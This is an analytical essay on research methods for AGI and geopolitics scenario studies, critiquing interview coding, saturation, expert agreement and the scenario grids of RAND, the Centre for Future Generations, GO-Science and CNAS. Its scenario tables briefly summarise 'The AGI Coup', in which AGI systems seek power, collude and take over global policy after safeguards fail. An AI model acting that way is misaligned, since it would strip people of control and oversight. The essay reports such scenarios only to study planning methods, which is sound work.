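The coder then groups related labels into themes. "Chance of an agreement" appears in two interviews, so it might go into a theme called "international governance". GO-Science tells researchers to expect themes after four or five interviews and to let them change as more notes come in. Whenever a theme changes, the coder has to reread the earlier notes, because the first interviewee may have raised an idea that had no label yet.

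*Comparing* the passages in a theme shows whether people who raise the same subject agree about it. The official thinks an agreement depends on how many parties there are, while the scholar thinks it depends on whether Beijing finds the terms humiliating. In a world with only two AGI powers, the official would expect a deal and the scholar might not. A coder who recorded only that both "mentioned governance" would lose this disagreement, which is the most useful information in the table for a scenario writer.

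The team writes a *codebook* to keep the labels consistent. In the codebook for *How Many Interviews Are Enough?* (Guest, Bunce and Johnson, 2006), each code had a short definition, a full definition, instructions on when to use it and when not to, and example quotes. For example, a team might instruct coders to use the label "centralization" when a speaker claims that the number of AGI developers changes an outcome, but not when a speaker only mentions that chips are scarce.

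A second coder now labels the same notes without seeing the first coder's work. Suppose they each decide whether 40 passages are about centralization. They both answer yes for 10 passages and no for 22, the first coder alone answers yes for 5, and the second alone for 3. They agree on 32 of 40 passages, or 80 percent, but some of that agreement is luck. The first coder answered yes 37.5 percent of the time and the second 32.5 percent, so two people choosing at random at those rates would agree on 0.375 × 0.325 + 0.625 × 0.675, or about 54 percent of passages. A statistic called *kappa* measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders achieved:

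κ = (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Guest and colleagues discussed every code that scored 0.5 or less, revised the codebook and recoded where necessary. Their final overall kappa was 0.82.

A high kappa shows that two people can apply the codebook in the same way, but they may both be wrong. Two colleagues who believe that chips are the decisive factor are likely to agree on which passages are about chips, even when they misread them. It helps if the second coder comes from outside the team and doesn't know which scenarios the team favours.

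Coders also depend on what is in the notes. Guest and colleagues recorded their interviews and worked from full transcripts, whereas Pavel and colleagues relied on a note-taker. A note-taker who summarizes the engineer's remark as "concentrated development gives first-mover advantage" has already coded it, and a second coder can't recover what the engineer said.

### One passage, several factors

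The engineer's remark could support at least three factors. One is centralization, since scarce chips keep the number of developers small. Another is access to chips, which Washington can restrict without reducing the number of American developers. A third is the security of Taiwan, where most of the factories for advanced chips are. Scenario writers who chose centralization would vary how many actors have AGI, and those who chose Taiwan would vary whether there is a war.

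If the team files the remark under centralization, it can truthfully report that one more expert's notes contain that theme, although the engineer never mentioned the number of developers. Something similar could have happened in RAND's study. Pavel and colleagues list several ways governments could control centralization, including export controls on chips, controls on the models themselves, rules about who may do AI research, and decisions to fund a few developers or many. An interviewee who brought up export controls may have been thinking mainly about China. Without the codebook, readers can't tell where such a remark was filed.

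Researchers call this the lumper-splitter problem. Guest and colleagues have met researchers with more than 500 codes and note that others take only four or five themes from a large set of interviews. Splitting keeps distinctions that matter but produces too many factors to discuss in a workshop, while lumping produces a short list of factors so broad that nearly everyone seems to have endorsed them. The best compromise is probably to code narrowly, combine the codes into themes afterwards, and publish both, so that readers who doubt a theme can separate it into its original codes.

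### What RAND's interviewees agreed about

Pavel and colleagues report their findings by theme in an appendix. The table below separates what interviewees broadly agreed on from what they disagreed on or were unsure about. An AI system is *aligned* if it reliably pursues the goals people intend.

| Subject | Broad agreement | Division or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Centralization | The number of AGI developers is critical, though other things matter too | How centralized development will be |
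| China | It is second to the United States in AI | Which policies would increase the American lead |
| Global governance | Cooperation is unlikely to work if Washington and Beijing distrust each other | Whether to build a "CERN for AI" or keep the lead within a group of trusted partners |
| Risk | AGI would be dangerous whether or not it is aligned | No clear division reported, though people emphasized different dangers |
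| Society | AGI would bring large gains in productivity and severe disruption | How large the gains would be |
| Institutions | Existing rules and international bodies are not up to the task | Which model to copy, and whom to include |

The reasons behind these views are more informative than the headings. Many interviewees thought a few AGI systems would be easier to govern than many, because if there were many, some would reach people who can't be trusted with them. They based their view of China on its large supply of AI developers, its big technology companies and state support. They worried that people could use even aligned AGI for cyberwarfare or disinformation, and that it might give a few governments or companies too much power. They also feared losing control of AI altogether, especially if AGI led to systems far more capable than people.

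Supporters of a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory that European countries fund jointly, wanted a single multilateral body to develop AGI. Sceptics doubted that this could work and preferred that the United States and its partners stay permanently ahead. Both sides wanted few developers, so recording that they all consider centralization important would be correct but would hide their disagreement about who should be in charge.

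Interviewees were similarly divided over partnerships between governments and AI companies. Several proposed a partnership that would combine private innovation with public oversight. A version meant to benefit the whole world might have to include America's rivals, and some interviewees thought a smaller partnership of the United States and its allies would serve American interests better.

In places, Pavel and colleagues make the agreement sound stronger than it was. One heading in the appendix presents geopolitical relationships as a major barrier to global governance, but the text below it reports "significant diversity of opinion" about whether those relationships would allow it. The study's conclusion goes further, saying that experts "consistently emphasized" that neither states nor companies can govern AGI alone. In the appendix, "several interviewees" proposed a public-private partnership,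 and the others were divided on it. Both statements can be true, because a person may think that governments need companies and still doubt that a partnership would work, but someone who reads only the conclusion would not learn of any doubt.

The conclusion also lists six critical factors: centralization, competition between the United States and China, relations between states and companies, the capacity for governance, alignment, and economic and social disruption. Five of them match themes in the appendix fairly well. The difficulty of alignment isn't a separate theme there, although interviewees worried about losing control of AI. It may have come mostly from the team's reading, which is a good source, but this means a factor in the conclusion didn't necessarily come from the interviews.

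### What "many" means

Pavel and colleagues use words such as "some", "several", "many" and "virtually all", rather than counts, to describe how many interviewees held each view. A reader can infer that at least a few people held each one, which is enough to put it on a list of possible factors. A reader can also infer fairly safely that more interviewees ranked China second than proposed a public-private partnership, but not whether "many" was a majority.

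It is also not always clear how many interviewees discussed a subject. Virtually all of them reportedly worried that society would not cope with AGI, but the printed script has no question about society's resilience. If 12 of the 26 interviewees brought it up and 11 of those were worried, that would be 92 percent of those who discussed it but 42 percent of everyone interviewed. The team may well have asked everyone in a follow-up, in which case "virtually all" would mean nearly all 26.

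Bleich and Pekkanen (2015) recommend reporting both the share of all interviewees who expressed a view and the share among only those who were asked about it or volunteered an opinion. The difference matters because the 14 people in the example who never discussed social resilience may still be worried about it.

### When to stop interviewing

Researchers often justify their sample size by *saturation*, the point at which further interviews stop producing new themes. GO-Science says the first 12 to 15 interviews inside an organization typically uncover most of the strategic issues. It recommends further interviews to find the remaining issues and involve more people, and interviews with outsiders to get different perspectives. This advice comes from practical experience, and GO-Science cites no measurements for it.

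Guest and colleagues measured saturation by coding 60 interviews six at a time and counting the new codes. The interviewees were women in Ghana and Nigeria at high risk of HIV, most of them sex workers, who talked about how they discussed sex and how honestly people answer researchers' questions about it. The first six Ghanaian interviews produced 80 codes, the next six produced 20, and the remaining 18 added only nine, so the first 12 supplied 92 percent of the Ghanaian codes. The 30 Nigerian interviews added five more codes, only one of which was new in substance.

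Later research gives similar numbers. *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research* (Hennink and Kaiser, 2022) reviewed 16 tests that used interviews and found that, apart from a few outliers, researchers reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews. On this evidence, RAND's 26 interviews look like more than enough to reach saturation.

But the interviewees in these tests mostly had a lot in common, such as a disease or a profession, and the questions were narrow. Guest and colleagues warn that 12 interviews will probably not be enough for a varied group and a vague subject. Engineers, diplomats and China scholars discussing AGI and world politics are a varied group with a very vague subject. One of the outliers is a closer match, because it looked for broad themes about water problems across four countries. It needed 20 to 40 interviews.

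Common themes also appear sooner than rare ones. After 12 interviews, Guest and colleagues had found 97 percent of the codes that were most frequent across all 60 interviews, but only 82 percent of the least frequent. The missing codes hardly matter in a study of what most people in a group experience, but they may matter a great deal to scenario writers, because a factor that only one specialist in thirty has noticed could still decide the outcome.

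Understanding a factor can also take more interviews than hearing about it. In one study of HIV patients that Hennink and Kaiser include, researchers identified 91 percent of the codes in nine interviews but needed 16 to 24 to understand what the codes covered. Similarly, an interviewer may hear "export controls" on the first day and need many more conversations to learn how smuggling, stockpiling and Chinese chipmaking affect them.

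### The chance of missing a factor

The 6 percent chance that 26 interviews miss a factor that one specialist in ten would mention comes from a general formula, which also covers rarer factors. Let *p* be the share of the sampled group who would raise a particular factor if interviewed. The chance that one randomly chosen member doesn't raise it is 1 − *p*. If interviewees answer independently, the chance that none of *n* people raises it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times:

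chance of missing the factor = (1 − *p*)^*n*

Rearranging this gives the number of interviews needed for any given chance of hearing the factor at least once. For a 95 percent chance, that number is ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

| Share who would raise the factor | Chance that 26 interviews miss it | Interviews needed for a 95 percent chance of hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 6 percent | 29 |
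| 5 percent | 26 percent | 59 |
| 2 percent | 59 percent | 149 |

There is probably more than one rare factor. If 20 factors would each come up in 5 percent of interviews, a study of 26 people would miss about five of those factors on average.

Hennink and Kaiser object to such formulas because researchers rarely interview a random sample, don't know *p* before they start, and, in qualitative work, mostly aren't trying to measure how common a theme is. They fear that the formulas lend studies a "misleading veil of scientific authenticity". This is a good objection to a team's claim that it needs exactly 59 interviews. It has less force when a reader applies the formula to a finished study, because one doesn't have to know *p* to see that 26 interviews can easily miss anything that only one specialist in fifty would mention.

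The same arithmetic shows a problem with the popular rule of ending a study after two or three interviews in a row without a new theme. Suppose that ten factors are still unheard and each has a 5 percent chance of coming up in any interview. The chance that three more interviews produce none of them is 0.95^30, or 21 percent. About one team in five would therefore stop with all ten factors still unheard.

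Claims of saturation therefore need support, but they seldom get it. Hennink and Kaiser cite a review of 15 years of interview studies in health journals, in which most articles didn't justify their sample size. Of those that did, 55 percent cited saturation, and none backed this up with procedures from their own study. Pavel and colleagues avoid this mistake by not claiming saturation, but they don't explain why they stopped at 26 or whether the last few interviews still produced new ideas.

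### Saturation and people outside the sample

Saturation applies only to the kinds of people the researchers interviewed. Van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can’t Get No) Saturation*, models a population as several smaller groups, each with its own types of source and its own codes. The population is saturated only when researchers have observed every code at least once. If only one group knows about a factor and nobody from that group takes part, *p* is zero among the people who could be interviewed, so the chance of missing the factor is 1 for any *n*.

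Guest and colleagues found a mild case of this. Some of their Nigerian interviewees worked from a college campus and typically didn't call themselves sex workers or their partners clients. Two of the five codes added from the Nigerian interviews were for these women, and more interviews in Ghana would not have produced those two. The new codes were variations on old ones, so missing them would have mattered little, but the researchers could only learn that by going to Nigeria.

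In a study of AGI, missing groups are likely to matter more. A team could reach saturation by interviewing people in Washington until it hears nothing new, without speaking to anyone who knows how provincial officials in China carry out Beijing's AI plans or how a Gulf state decides whose chips to buy. Researchers should therefore report saturation separately for each group, and describe a group with only two interviewees as not saturated, even if those two agreed about everything.

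### What agreement is worth

When experts influence one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent experts. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. Statisticians call that smaller number the *effective sample size*.

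Suppose that *n* experts estimate the same quantity, such as the chance that AGI will exist by 2035, and that the error in each estimate has variance σ². If the errors are independent, their average has variance σ²/*n*. If every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The number of independent experts who would give an equally precise average is therefore:

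effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 26 experts and *r* = 0.3, the effective sample size is 26/8.5, or about three. More interviews would hardly help, because the effective sample size approaches 1/*r* as *n* grows. Even a thousand such experts would be equivalent to only 3.3 independent ones. If *r* is 0.1, 26 experts are equivalent to about seven.

The 0.3 is only an illustration, since nobody can measure how experts' errors about AGI are correlated until the outcomes are known. Cooke and Kallen examined a study in which experts estimated quantities whose true values were known, and compared whether each expert's middle estimates were too high or too low. All of the experts were positively correlated, so they tended to err in the same direction. The formula also describes averages, and it applies only loosely to a list of factors.

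Shared information is one cause of correlated errors, and Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, analysed how a decision-maker should combine such opinions. Specialists on AGI and geopolitics read many of the same essays, have colleagues in common, comment on one another's drafts and meet at the same workshops, so a dozen people may give the interviewer an argument that nobody in their circle has questioned. RAND's team looked for prominent commentators on these subjects, who probably read each other more than most.

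Agreement alone doesn't show that errors are correlated, because people also agree when they can all see the same facts. Nearly all of RAND's interviewees ranked China second in AI, which they could check against published models and the size of Chinese companies. Their agreement is good evidence, although an outsider could have reached the same conclusion without interviewing them. There are no results to show whether a world with few AGI developers would be safer, so agreement about that could easily come from shared reading, or from an interview that kept returning to the subject.

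Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing interviewees from separate circles. Suppose that 13 of the 26 come from one circle and 13 from another, with a correlation of 0.3 within each circle and none between them. Each circle is then equivalent to 13/4.6, or 2.8, independent experts, and the two together to almost six instead of three. Interviewers can also ask what convinced each person, then count the separate reasons as well as the people. If 15 interviewees expect chips to limit the number of AGI developers, and 12 of them cite the same essay, the next step is to check the essay.

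### Frequent mention and importance

Guest and colleagues judged a code's importance by how many people raised it independently. This is better than counting mentions, since one talkative person could repeat the same idea in 20 answers. It was reasonable for their purpose, because they wanted to know what women in a particular situation commonly experienced.

The number of interviewees who mention a factor depends on how much it matters, but also on the questions, that month's news and what people enjoy discussing. Everyone may bring up chips because new export controls have just been announced, while only one former official mentions that a president could be asleep, ill or in the middle of an election when AGI arrives. If that is a real possibility, it is no less important because the other 25 interviewees didn't mention it.

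GO-Science tells interviewers to look for comments that contradict the accepted view, as well as issues that come up repeatedly. It considers challenging or uncomfortable views especially worth examining later in the project. Following this advice could fill a list with eccentric ideas, so researchers need a reason to keep each one. Bleich and Pekkanen suggest that researchers may rely on one or two interviews if the speaker gave information that ran against their own interests, or was at the centre of events while others were only marginally involved.

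A useful list of factors would therefore record more than a name and a count. For "access to chips", an entry might look like this:

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Raised without prompting | 14 of 26 |
| Raised after a prompt | 6 of the other 12 |
| How it is supposed to work | Scarce chips limit who can train the largest models |
| Strongest objection | New training methods may need far fewer chips |
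| Who has first-hand knowledge | Two engineers and one export-control lawyer |
| Where the idea came from | Nine people cited the same two reports |

This takes more work than writing "many experts mentioned chips", but it keeps the information the team will need to decide how much the factor matters.

### What a study should report

Bleich and Pekkanen's table of people approached is part of a longer *interview methods appendix*, which they recommend for any study that relies heavily on interviews. The items on the left below are based on their proposal, and those on the right show what Pavel and colleagues disclose:

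| Item | RAND's study |
|---|---|
| How the researchers chose whom to approach | A search for prominent commentators, described in general terms |
| Invitations, refusals and people who never replied | Not given |
| In person, by phone or online | Not given |
| Format and length | Semi-structured, about an hour, with the full script |
| How they recorded the answers | A note-taker was present |
| Saturation | Not given |
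| How consistent opinions were | Described in words, without counts |

This record is mixed, but it compares well with academic practice. In *Elite Interviewing in Political Science*, Tuncel examined 145 articles from leading political science journals, published between 2000 and 2023. About 26 percent didn't give the number of interviews, 71 percent didn't discuss how interviewees were recruited, and only 10 percent published their questions. Pavel and colleagues gave the number of interviews, published their questions and described recruitment, although only briefly. Tuncel also found that articles with an online appendix were more likely to explain how consent and anonymity were handled.

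Bleich and Pekkanen illustrate their proposal with an imaginary study of how Germany dealt with far-right parties. They report saturation separately for each group. Interviews reached it for mainstream politicians, civil servants and anti-racist organizations, but not for judges or the far right, and nobody from the far right gave an interview. They still rate the study's overall saturation as "high". The separate rows are much more useful than this overall rating, which leaves out the fact that the people the study is about are missing. They also suggest reporting saturation by research question, which would suit RAND's study well because its interviews could be saturated on why centralization matters but far from saturated on what China would do about it.

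Bleich and Pekkanen would like researchers to publish full transcripts, after a delay if necessary. Readers could then check the coding, and historians could use the interviews decades later. They accept that this is often impossible. Tuncel adds that copying the data-sharing habits of quantitative research can be unethical, or even dangerous for the people involved. Only two of the 145 articles offered transcripts or recordings on request.

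Counts carry much less risk because a figure like "nineteen of 26" doesn't identify anyone, and RAND's team could have made them before destroying its notes. If a team breaks counts down by group, it should merge small groups, as with invitation totals. A team can also publish the codebook with short paraphrases that the interviewees have approved.

A team that must destroy its notes can still have someone check them first. An outside coder who has signed the same confidentiality agreement could code a sample of the notes and publish the kappa, along with a judgment on whether "many" and "virtually all" were fair descriptions. Interviewees would have to agree to this in advance, and a few might refuse to take part. Readers would also have to trust the outside coder, who would have less reason than the team to find a neat pattern.

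## From factors to scenarios

An interview study can produce thirty or forty factors. Just ten factors with two possible outcomes each give 1,024 possible futures, more than anyone would read. Scenario teams therefore choose a few critical uncertainties, combine their outcomes, discard most of the combinations and write stories about the rest. Three recent studies did this differently, and experts played a different role in each.

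### Cutting the list

Teams usually shorten the list by rating each factor's importance and uncertainty. *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence and the Question of Control* (2022), by Kyle Kilian, Christopher Ventura and Mark Bailey, was an early attempt to have experts do this kind of rating for advanced AI. They surveyed specialists in the public and private sectors about the likelihood and impact of possible developments. The specialists were less certain about a future with one very powerful AI agent than about one with many interacting systems.

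In such ratings, "uncertain" can mean that each expert is unsure or that the experts disagree. Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that somebody will find a reliable way to align AI by 2035. If all ten answer 50 percent, each is unsure. If five answer 95 percent and five answer 5 percent, each is nearly sure, but the average is still 50 percent and the team knows no more about what will happen. A team that asks only how unsure each expert feels would drop alignment from its list in the second case. About half of the variation in the LEAP forecasts came from disagreement between experts, so this problem isn't rare.

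The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, added a test of cause and effect for the scenarios it completed in April 2025. It began with 25 factors (which it calls "parameters") that could change a major decision about AI, and kept nine. (Its published lists contain only 22.) It dropped factors that matter mainly because of what they lead to, such as a breakthrough in producing training data, which could allow AI research to be automated. It also dropped factors that mostly follow from others, such as job losses, which depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes.

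GO-Science did the opposite with jobs. In 2026 it made labour displacement a separate critical uncertainty, because peer reviewers had objected that its 2023 scenarios mixed up how widely people use AI with how it affects employment. Both choices are defensible. Even if a factor is a consequence of AI progress, it can be what a ministry most needs to plan for.

Planners also have to separate what they can't know from what they can decide. GO-Science leaves British policy out of its scenarios so that departments can test policies against them. Pavel and colleagues, by contrast, chose centralization partly because Washington can influence it, for example through export controls on chips. Their scenarios are useful for showing why export controls might matter, but less useful for testing them, because each scenario already assumes that the controls worked or failed.

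### RAND's eight scenarios

Pavel and colleagues combined two degrees of centralization in AGI development with four geopolitical outcomes. Either several actors race closely to develop AGI, or one actor leads. The four outcomes are that AGI empowers the United States, that it empowers U.S. adversaries, that it weakens both, or that its development stops.

| Scenario | Who develops AGI, and the outcome | What happens | An assumption behind it |
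|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several actors; the United States gains | Several countries build AGI, but America and its allies adopt it faster and restrict rivals' access to chips | Allies keep cooperating, and defence keeps pace with attack |
| 2. Cold War 2 | Several actors; adversaries gain | China reaches rough parity with the United States, and both arm themselves with AGI | AGI remains so expensive that only large firms and states can build it |
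| 3. The Wild Frontier | Several actors; both sides lose | AGI spreads to companies, criminals and political radicals | AGI is cheap and easy to copy |
| 4. The Corked Bottle | Several actors; development stops | After a serious AI accident, countries sign a treaty restricting AGI | The accident comes early enough for a treaty to work |
| 5. The New '90s | One actor; the United States gains | American companies and their government stay more than a year ahead | Attack is easier than defence, so Washington takes direct control |
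| 6. Authoritarian Advantage | One actor; China gains | China exports surveillance technology while America struggles with unemployment and disinformation | AGI suits authoritarian governments better than democracies |
| 7. The AGI Coup | One actor; both sides lose | AGI systems coordinate and take over much of global policy | The systems seek power, and safeguards fail |
| 8. Mushroom Cloud Computing | One actor; development stops | China fears falling behind for good and may threaten Taiwan | Controlling a few key suppliers is enough to stop a rival |

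Pavel and colleagues admit that the two axes are not fully independent. If training becomes much cheaper, more actors can build AGI, which makes it harder for the United States to dominate. Government policy in turn affects the number of developers, because governments can restrict chips or pool their research. Some boxes in the grid are therefore much more likely than others, but each gets one scenario of about the same length, so a reader could easily assume that all eight are equally likely.

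A larger difficulty is that the geopolitical axis is a result. In the usual version of this method, both axes are causes, such as how fast AI improves and how many actors can build it, and the team works out who gains. Pavel and colleagues fixed who gains first and then looked for a path to it. Working backwards is a good way to find assumptions, which is what they wanted from assumption-based planning. It also ensures that the scenarios include futures in which the United States loses.

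But the grid can't show that centralization affects who gains, because every outcome appears once under each degree of centralization. The study's summary nevertheless presents the scenarios as showing that centralization is crucial in determining the outcome. The assumptions in the last column explain most of the outcomes. For example, the United States gains in both scenario 1 and scenario 5, and in scenario 5 Washington takes control because attack has become easier than defence.

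Crossing two causes would have avoided this, such as whether AGI is cheap or expensive to build and whether it makes attack or defence easier. If it is cheap and favours attack, the result looks like The Wild Frontier. If it is expensive and favours attack, the result could be The New '90s or a Chinese version of it. The team would then have to argue about which country gains, and interviewees could help with that.

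Several stories also fit poorly in their cells of the grid. Cold War 2 is classed as a gain for America's adversaries, although it ends in a rough balance. In The Corked Bottle, both powers secretly continue the development that the treaty is supposed to restrict. The AGI Coup is in the row where one actor leads, but in it a few companies race one another to develop AGI. The problem is more with the sorting than with the stories themselves, but it matters to anyone who uses the grid to draw conclusions about centralization.

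### An outcome the grid leaves out

Pavel and colleagues considered a fifth outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain on the rest of the world, but merged it into the others because one side would usually gain more. They include no scenario in which AGI arrives and the balance of power hardly changes, because they assumed from the start that AGI would be transformative.

CNAS takes that possibility more seriously in its 2026 report on superpowers and AGI. The report argues that a country must still turn AGI into wealth, power and influence, and that this could sometimes be impractical, for example if using AGI for a task costs more than the alternatives. It describes five ways AGI could shift power: economic growth, control of information, new military capabilities, loss of control over AI, and effects on domestic politics. It then considers the choices governments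 face when both countries are pursuing AGI, when one is close, when one has it and when both do.

These five mechanisms would be a useful addition to RAND's outcome axis, because a writer who uses them has to explain how AGI "empowers the United States". They don't appear to come from interviews. The CNAS report's executive summary and introduction describe the method as "informed speculation" based on the history of American–Chinese competition, international relations and global security, and mention no interviews. Readers can judge the reasoning, but they shouldn't count the report as a survey of expert opinion.

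### What happened to RAND's drafts

RAND's interviewees saw the five earlier outcomes from the interview script, but none of the eight final scenarios. Pavel and colleagues don't explain in detail how each outcome changed, so the matches below are based on resemblance.

| Draft | Closest final scenario | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| New Renaissance | None | Its scientific boom reappears in scenarios 1 and 5, where it mainly helps America |
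| The Corked Bottle | The Corked Bottle | A halt becomes a treaty that both powers evade |
| The New AI-Driven Enlightenment | The AGI Coup | AGI systems now collude to take power |
| The SuperAGIPower | The New '90s and Authoritarian Advantage | One story becomes two, depending on which country leads |
| Anarchy | The Wild Frontier | States and companies now compete alongside nonstate actors |

One draft scenario therefore kept its name, three continued under new names, and one no longer appears as a separate scenario. Cold War 2 and Mushroom Cloud Computing don't clearly derive from any of the drafts. The democratic coalition scenario is also mostly new, though the draft about a dominant power allowed for an alliance.

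The interviews contributed most to the range of outcomes. Interviewees disliked reducing the future to America "winning" or "losing", and expected a broader transformation with mixed effects. These views fit well with the decision to include futures in which both sides lose power. The coalition of democracies also resembles the group of trusted partners that some interviewees favoured.

Other interviewees wanted a "CERN for AI", but in none of the eight scenarios does a single international body develop AGI. The team may have had good reasons to leave this out, such as the distrust between Washington and Beijing, but improbability alone can't be one of them, because they chose scenarios for their impact. New Renaissance was the only draft in which AGI clearly benefited humanity as a whole, and once it was gone, the best remaining futures were good for the United States.

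The origin of Mushroom Cloud Computing is less clear. The published interview themes include distrust between the two powers but not a Chinese attack to prevent an American lead. Pavel and colleagues also cite *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. The scenario could have come from an interview, that paper, the study's two peer reviewers or the team's own discussions. A short log of the source of each major change would have shown which, without identifying any interviewee.

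### The Centre for Future Generations' 512 combinations

*Morphological analysis*, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, lets a team work with more than two critical uncertainties. The team lists the possible outcomes of each factor, forms every combination and removes those whose outcomes can't occur together. It can save work by checking small groups of outcomes instead of whole futures.

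The Centre for Future Generations turned its nine factors into yes-or-no questions:

- Can AI agents do ordinary office tasks reliably?
- Can AI make AI research at least three times faster?
- Do guardrails prevent large-scale misuse?
- Is there a dependable way to align AI that is too capable for people to check?
- Does the United States have only a narrow lead over China?
- Is one developer clearly in front?
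- Are the weights of a very powerful model public?
- Have Washington and Beijing both launched huge projects to beat each other?
- Have at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to restrict AI development?

Nine such questions give 2^9 = 512 combinations of answers. These contain only 144 different pairs of answers, because there are 36 pairs of questions and four ways to answer each pair. Ruling out one pair of answers removes a quarter of all combinations.

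One pair the team ruled out was an American–Chinese race without automated AI research, which removed 128 combinations and left 384. The team reasoned that AI would probably not become such a national priority unless it could speed up its own development. This is plausible, but governments can also race because of what they expect or fear. Pavel and colleagues point out that beliefs about AGI's value could cause a conflict whatever the technology can do. If so, some of the 128 deleted futures are quite realistic, and a ministry would want to know about a costly race for a technology that doesn't yet exist.

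The team also ruled out futures with a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead and no treaty. These three answers occur together in one of every eight combinations. The questions about the race and automated research don't affect that proportion, so this exclusion removed 48 of the remaining 384 combinations and left 336.

The Centre for Future Generations defines "narrow American lead" in two incompatible ways, and whether this exclusion makes sense depends on which one applies. In its table of parameters, the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, but in the explanation of the exclusion, the United States is at least a year ahead. A front-runner has to be at least a year ahead of all its competitors. Under the second definition, an American company could meet that condition, so there would be no contradiction. The team must have meant the definition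 in the table.

That definition rules out an American front-runner, who would be a year or more ahead of China, but not a Chinese one. If a Chinese developer leads by 18 months, the leading American developer is 18 months behind, which still counts as less than a year ahead. Read literally, the exclusion therefore removes every future in which a Chinese developer has a clear lead and there is no treaty. It also removes futures in which a developer from a third country is far ahead while the American and Chinese developers are close together.

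The team may have intended "narrow lead" to mean that the US is ahead by less than a year. Scenarios with China ahead would then remain after the exclusion, under the answer "no", but so would scenarios with the US two years ahead, and a planner in Brussels or Tokyo would prepare very differently for the two. The team could fix this by allowing three answers: the US at least a year ahead, China at least a year ahead, or neither. It would then start with 768 combinations instead of 512, but could no longer exclude a Chinese lead by accident.

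The team also excluded futures with neither automated AI research nor a dependable way to align very capable AI, reasoning that alignment matters less when AI is less capable. This leaves 280. It then excluded futures with powerful open models that nobody misuses on a large scale, because it considered misuse more relevant to policy. The answers printed beside this explanation describe the reverse, an open model *without* adequate guardrails, but either version removes a quarter of the remaining futures, leaving 210.

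The four published exclusions remove about 60 percent of the combinations. The team then reduced the rest to ten narratives through internal discussion, by grouping similar futures and asking which ones policymakers most needed to see. Morphological analysis made some of the decisions visible enough for outsiders to find mistakes in them, which is an advantage over simply picking ten stories. However, the choice of scenarios still depended mostly on the team's judgment.

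After drafting the scenarios, the team consulted 20 experts from universities, civil society and government, excluding anyone who worked directly for industry. The experts received drafts in September 2024, attended feedback sessions in November and could also comment in writing. The team describes the process as borrowing from the Delphi method, but the open discussions make it closer to peer review.

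The experts changed at least one important assumption. The team had expected an AI arms race to lead to acute conflict, but some experts thought a long, tense rivalry was also plausible, and the published arms-race scenario has both endings. The experts deserve less credit for a late revision to the scenario about a rapid take-off. The team made it after China's DeepSeek and Alibaba released strong open models, and concedes that it made such late updates without structured outside feedback.

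The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios with two endings each, organized by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralized or decentralized. Although the team worked with nine factors, the published set again uses two axes, one of them much like RAND's. Two axes are far easier to remember than nine factors, but a reader who sees only the summary won't know which combinations the team excluded.

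### Britain's six critical uncertainties

GO-Science combined workshops with morphological analysis for its 2023 scenarios, drawing on more than 70 experts. In 2026 it kept the basic structure and rewrote the evidence behind it with Britain's AI Security Institute and technology ministry. Experts contributed through workshops and peer review, and GO-Science then tested the draft scenarios in further workshops. Its methodology chapter doesn't give the number of experts for 2026 or describe a new vote on which scenarios to keep.

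Each of the six critical uncertainties has a scale from 1 to 5. Using only the two ends of each scale would give 64 combinations, and using all five points would give 15,625, but GO-Science mostly adapted the scenarios it already had:

| 2023 scenario | 2026 scenario | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Adoption falls from 2 to 1, and models become more accessible |
| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1, with more attention to the benefits of open models |
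| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption rises from 3 to 5 |
| AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Safety falls from 4 to 1, and cooperation from 2 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | Augmented Growth takes its place in the set |

GO-Science added an optimistic scenario, Augmented Growth, partly to balance risks with opportunities. In it, capable AI creates an economic boom but people keep control of most tasks. Balance is a reasonable aim for a set of planning tools, but it means that the number of optimistic scenarios is not evidence of how optimistic the experts were.

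Because Open Frontier has a lower capability score, the only scenario where AI outperforms experts at virtually everything is one where the United States controls access to the best systems. Someone who worries about expert-level AI that anybody can download has to look elsewhere, perhaps to The Wild Frontier.

GO-Science also has trouble with axes that influence each other. It generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, while acknowledging that laws, costs or public distrust could keep adoption low. Its scenarios don't include a future in which AI is highly capable but few organizations are allowed to use it, though such a future is quite plausible and would be well suited to a health ministry's planning.

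The lowest point on an axis can also go out of date. A capability score of 1, which applies to both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, describes AI in 2030 that supports scientific discoveries but can't drive breakthroughs on its own. GO-Science published this in June 2026, and AI agents found the Navier–Stokes proof less than three months later. The proof built on a strategy from human mathematicians, so it is debatable whether the agents found it on their own. Still, two of the five scenarios now start from a description of AI in 2030 that looks too modest for 2026. Their stories about weak adoption or cheap Chinese models may remain useful, but they need an explanation other than weak AI.

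### When support goes in a circle

Expert support becomes circular when a team puts an idea into its scenarios and later treats the idea's presence there as evidence for it. Pavel and colleagues come close to this when they conclude that several critical factors "consistently emerged" across the eight scenarios and in the interviews, with centralization at the top. Centralization was one of the two scenario axes, so it had to appear in all eight. Only the interviews could support it independently, but the interviewers had asked people to compare outcomes that differed in who controlled AGI.

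Experts can also appear to endorse a scenario when they have only reviewed it. If a team shows a draft to 20 people and 15 suggest improvements, a later reader may see "developed with 20 experts" and assume that all 20 found the result convincing. Some may have thought the whole scenario implausible but corrected only a detail about chips.

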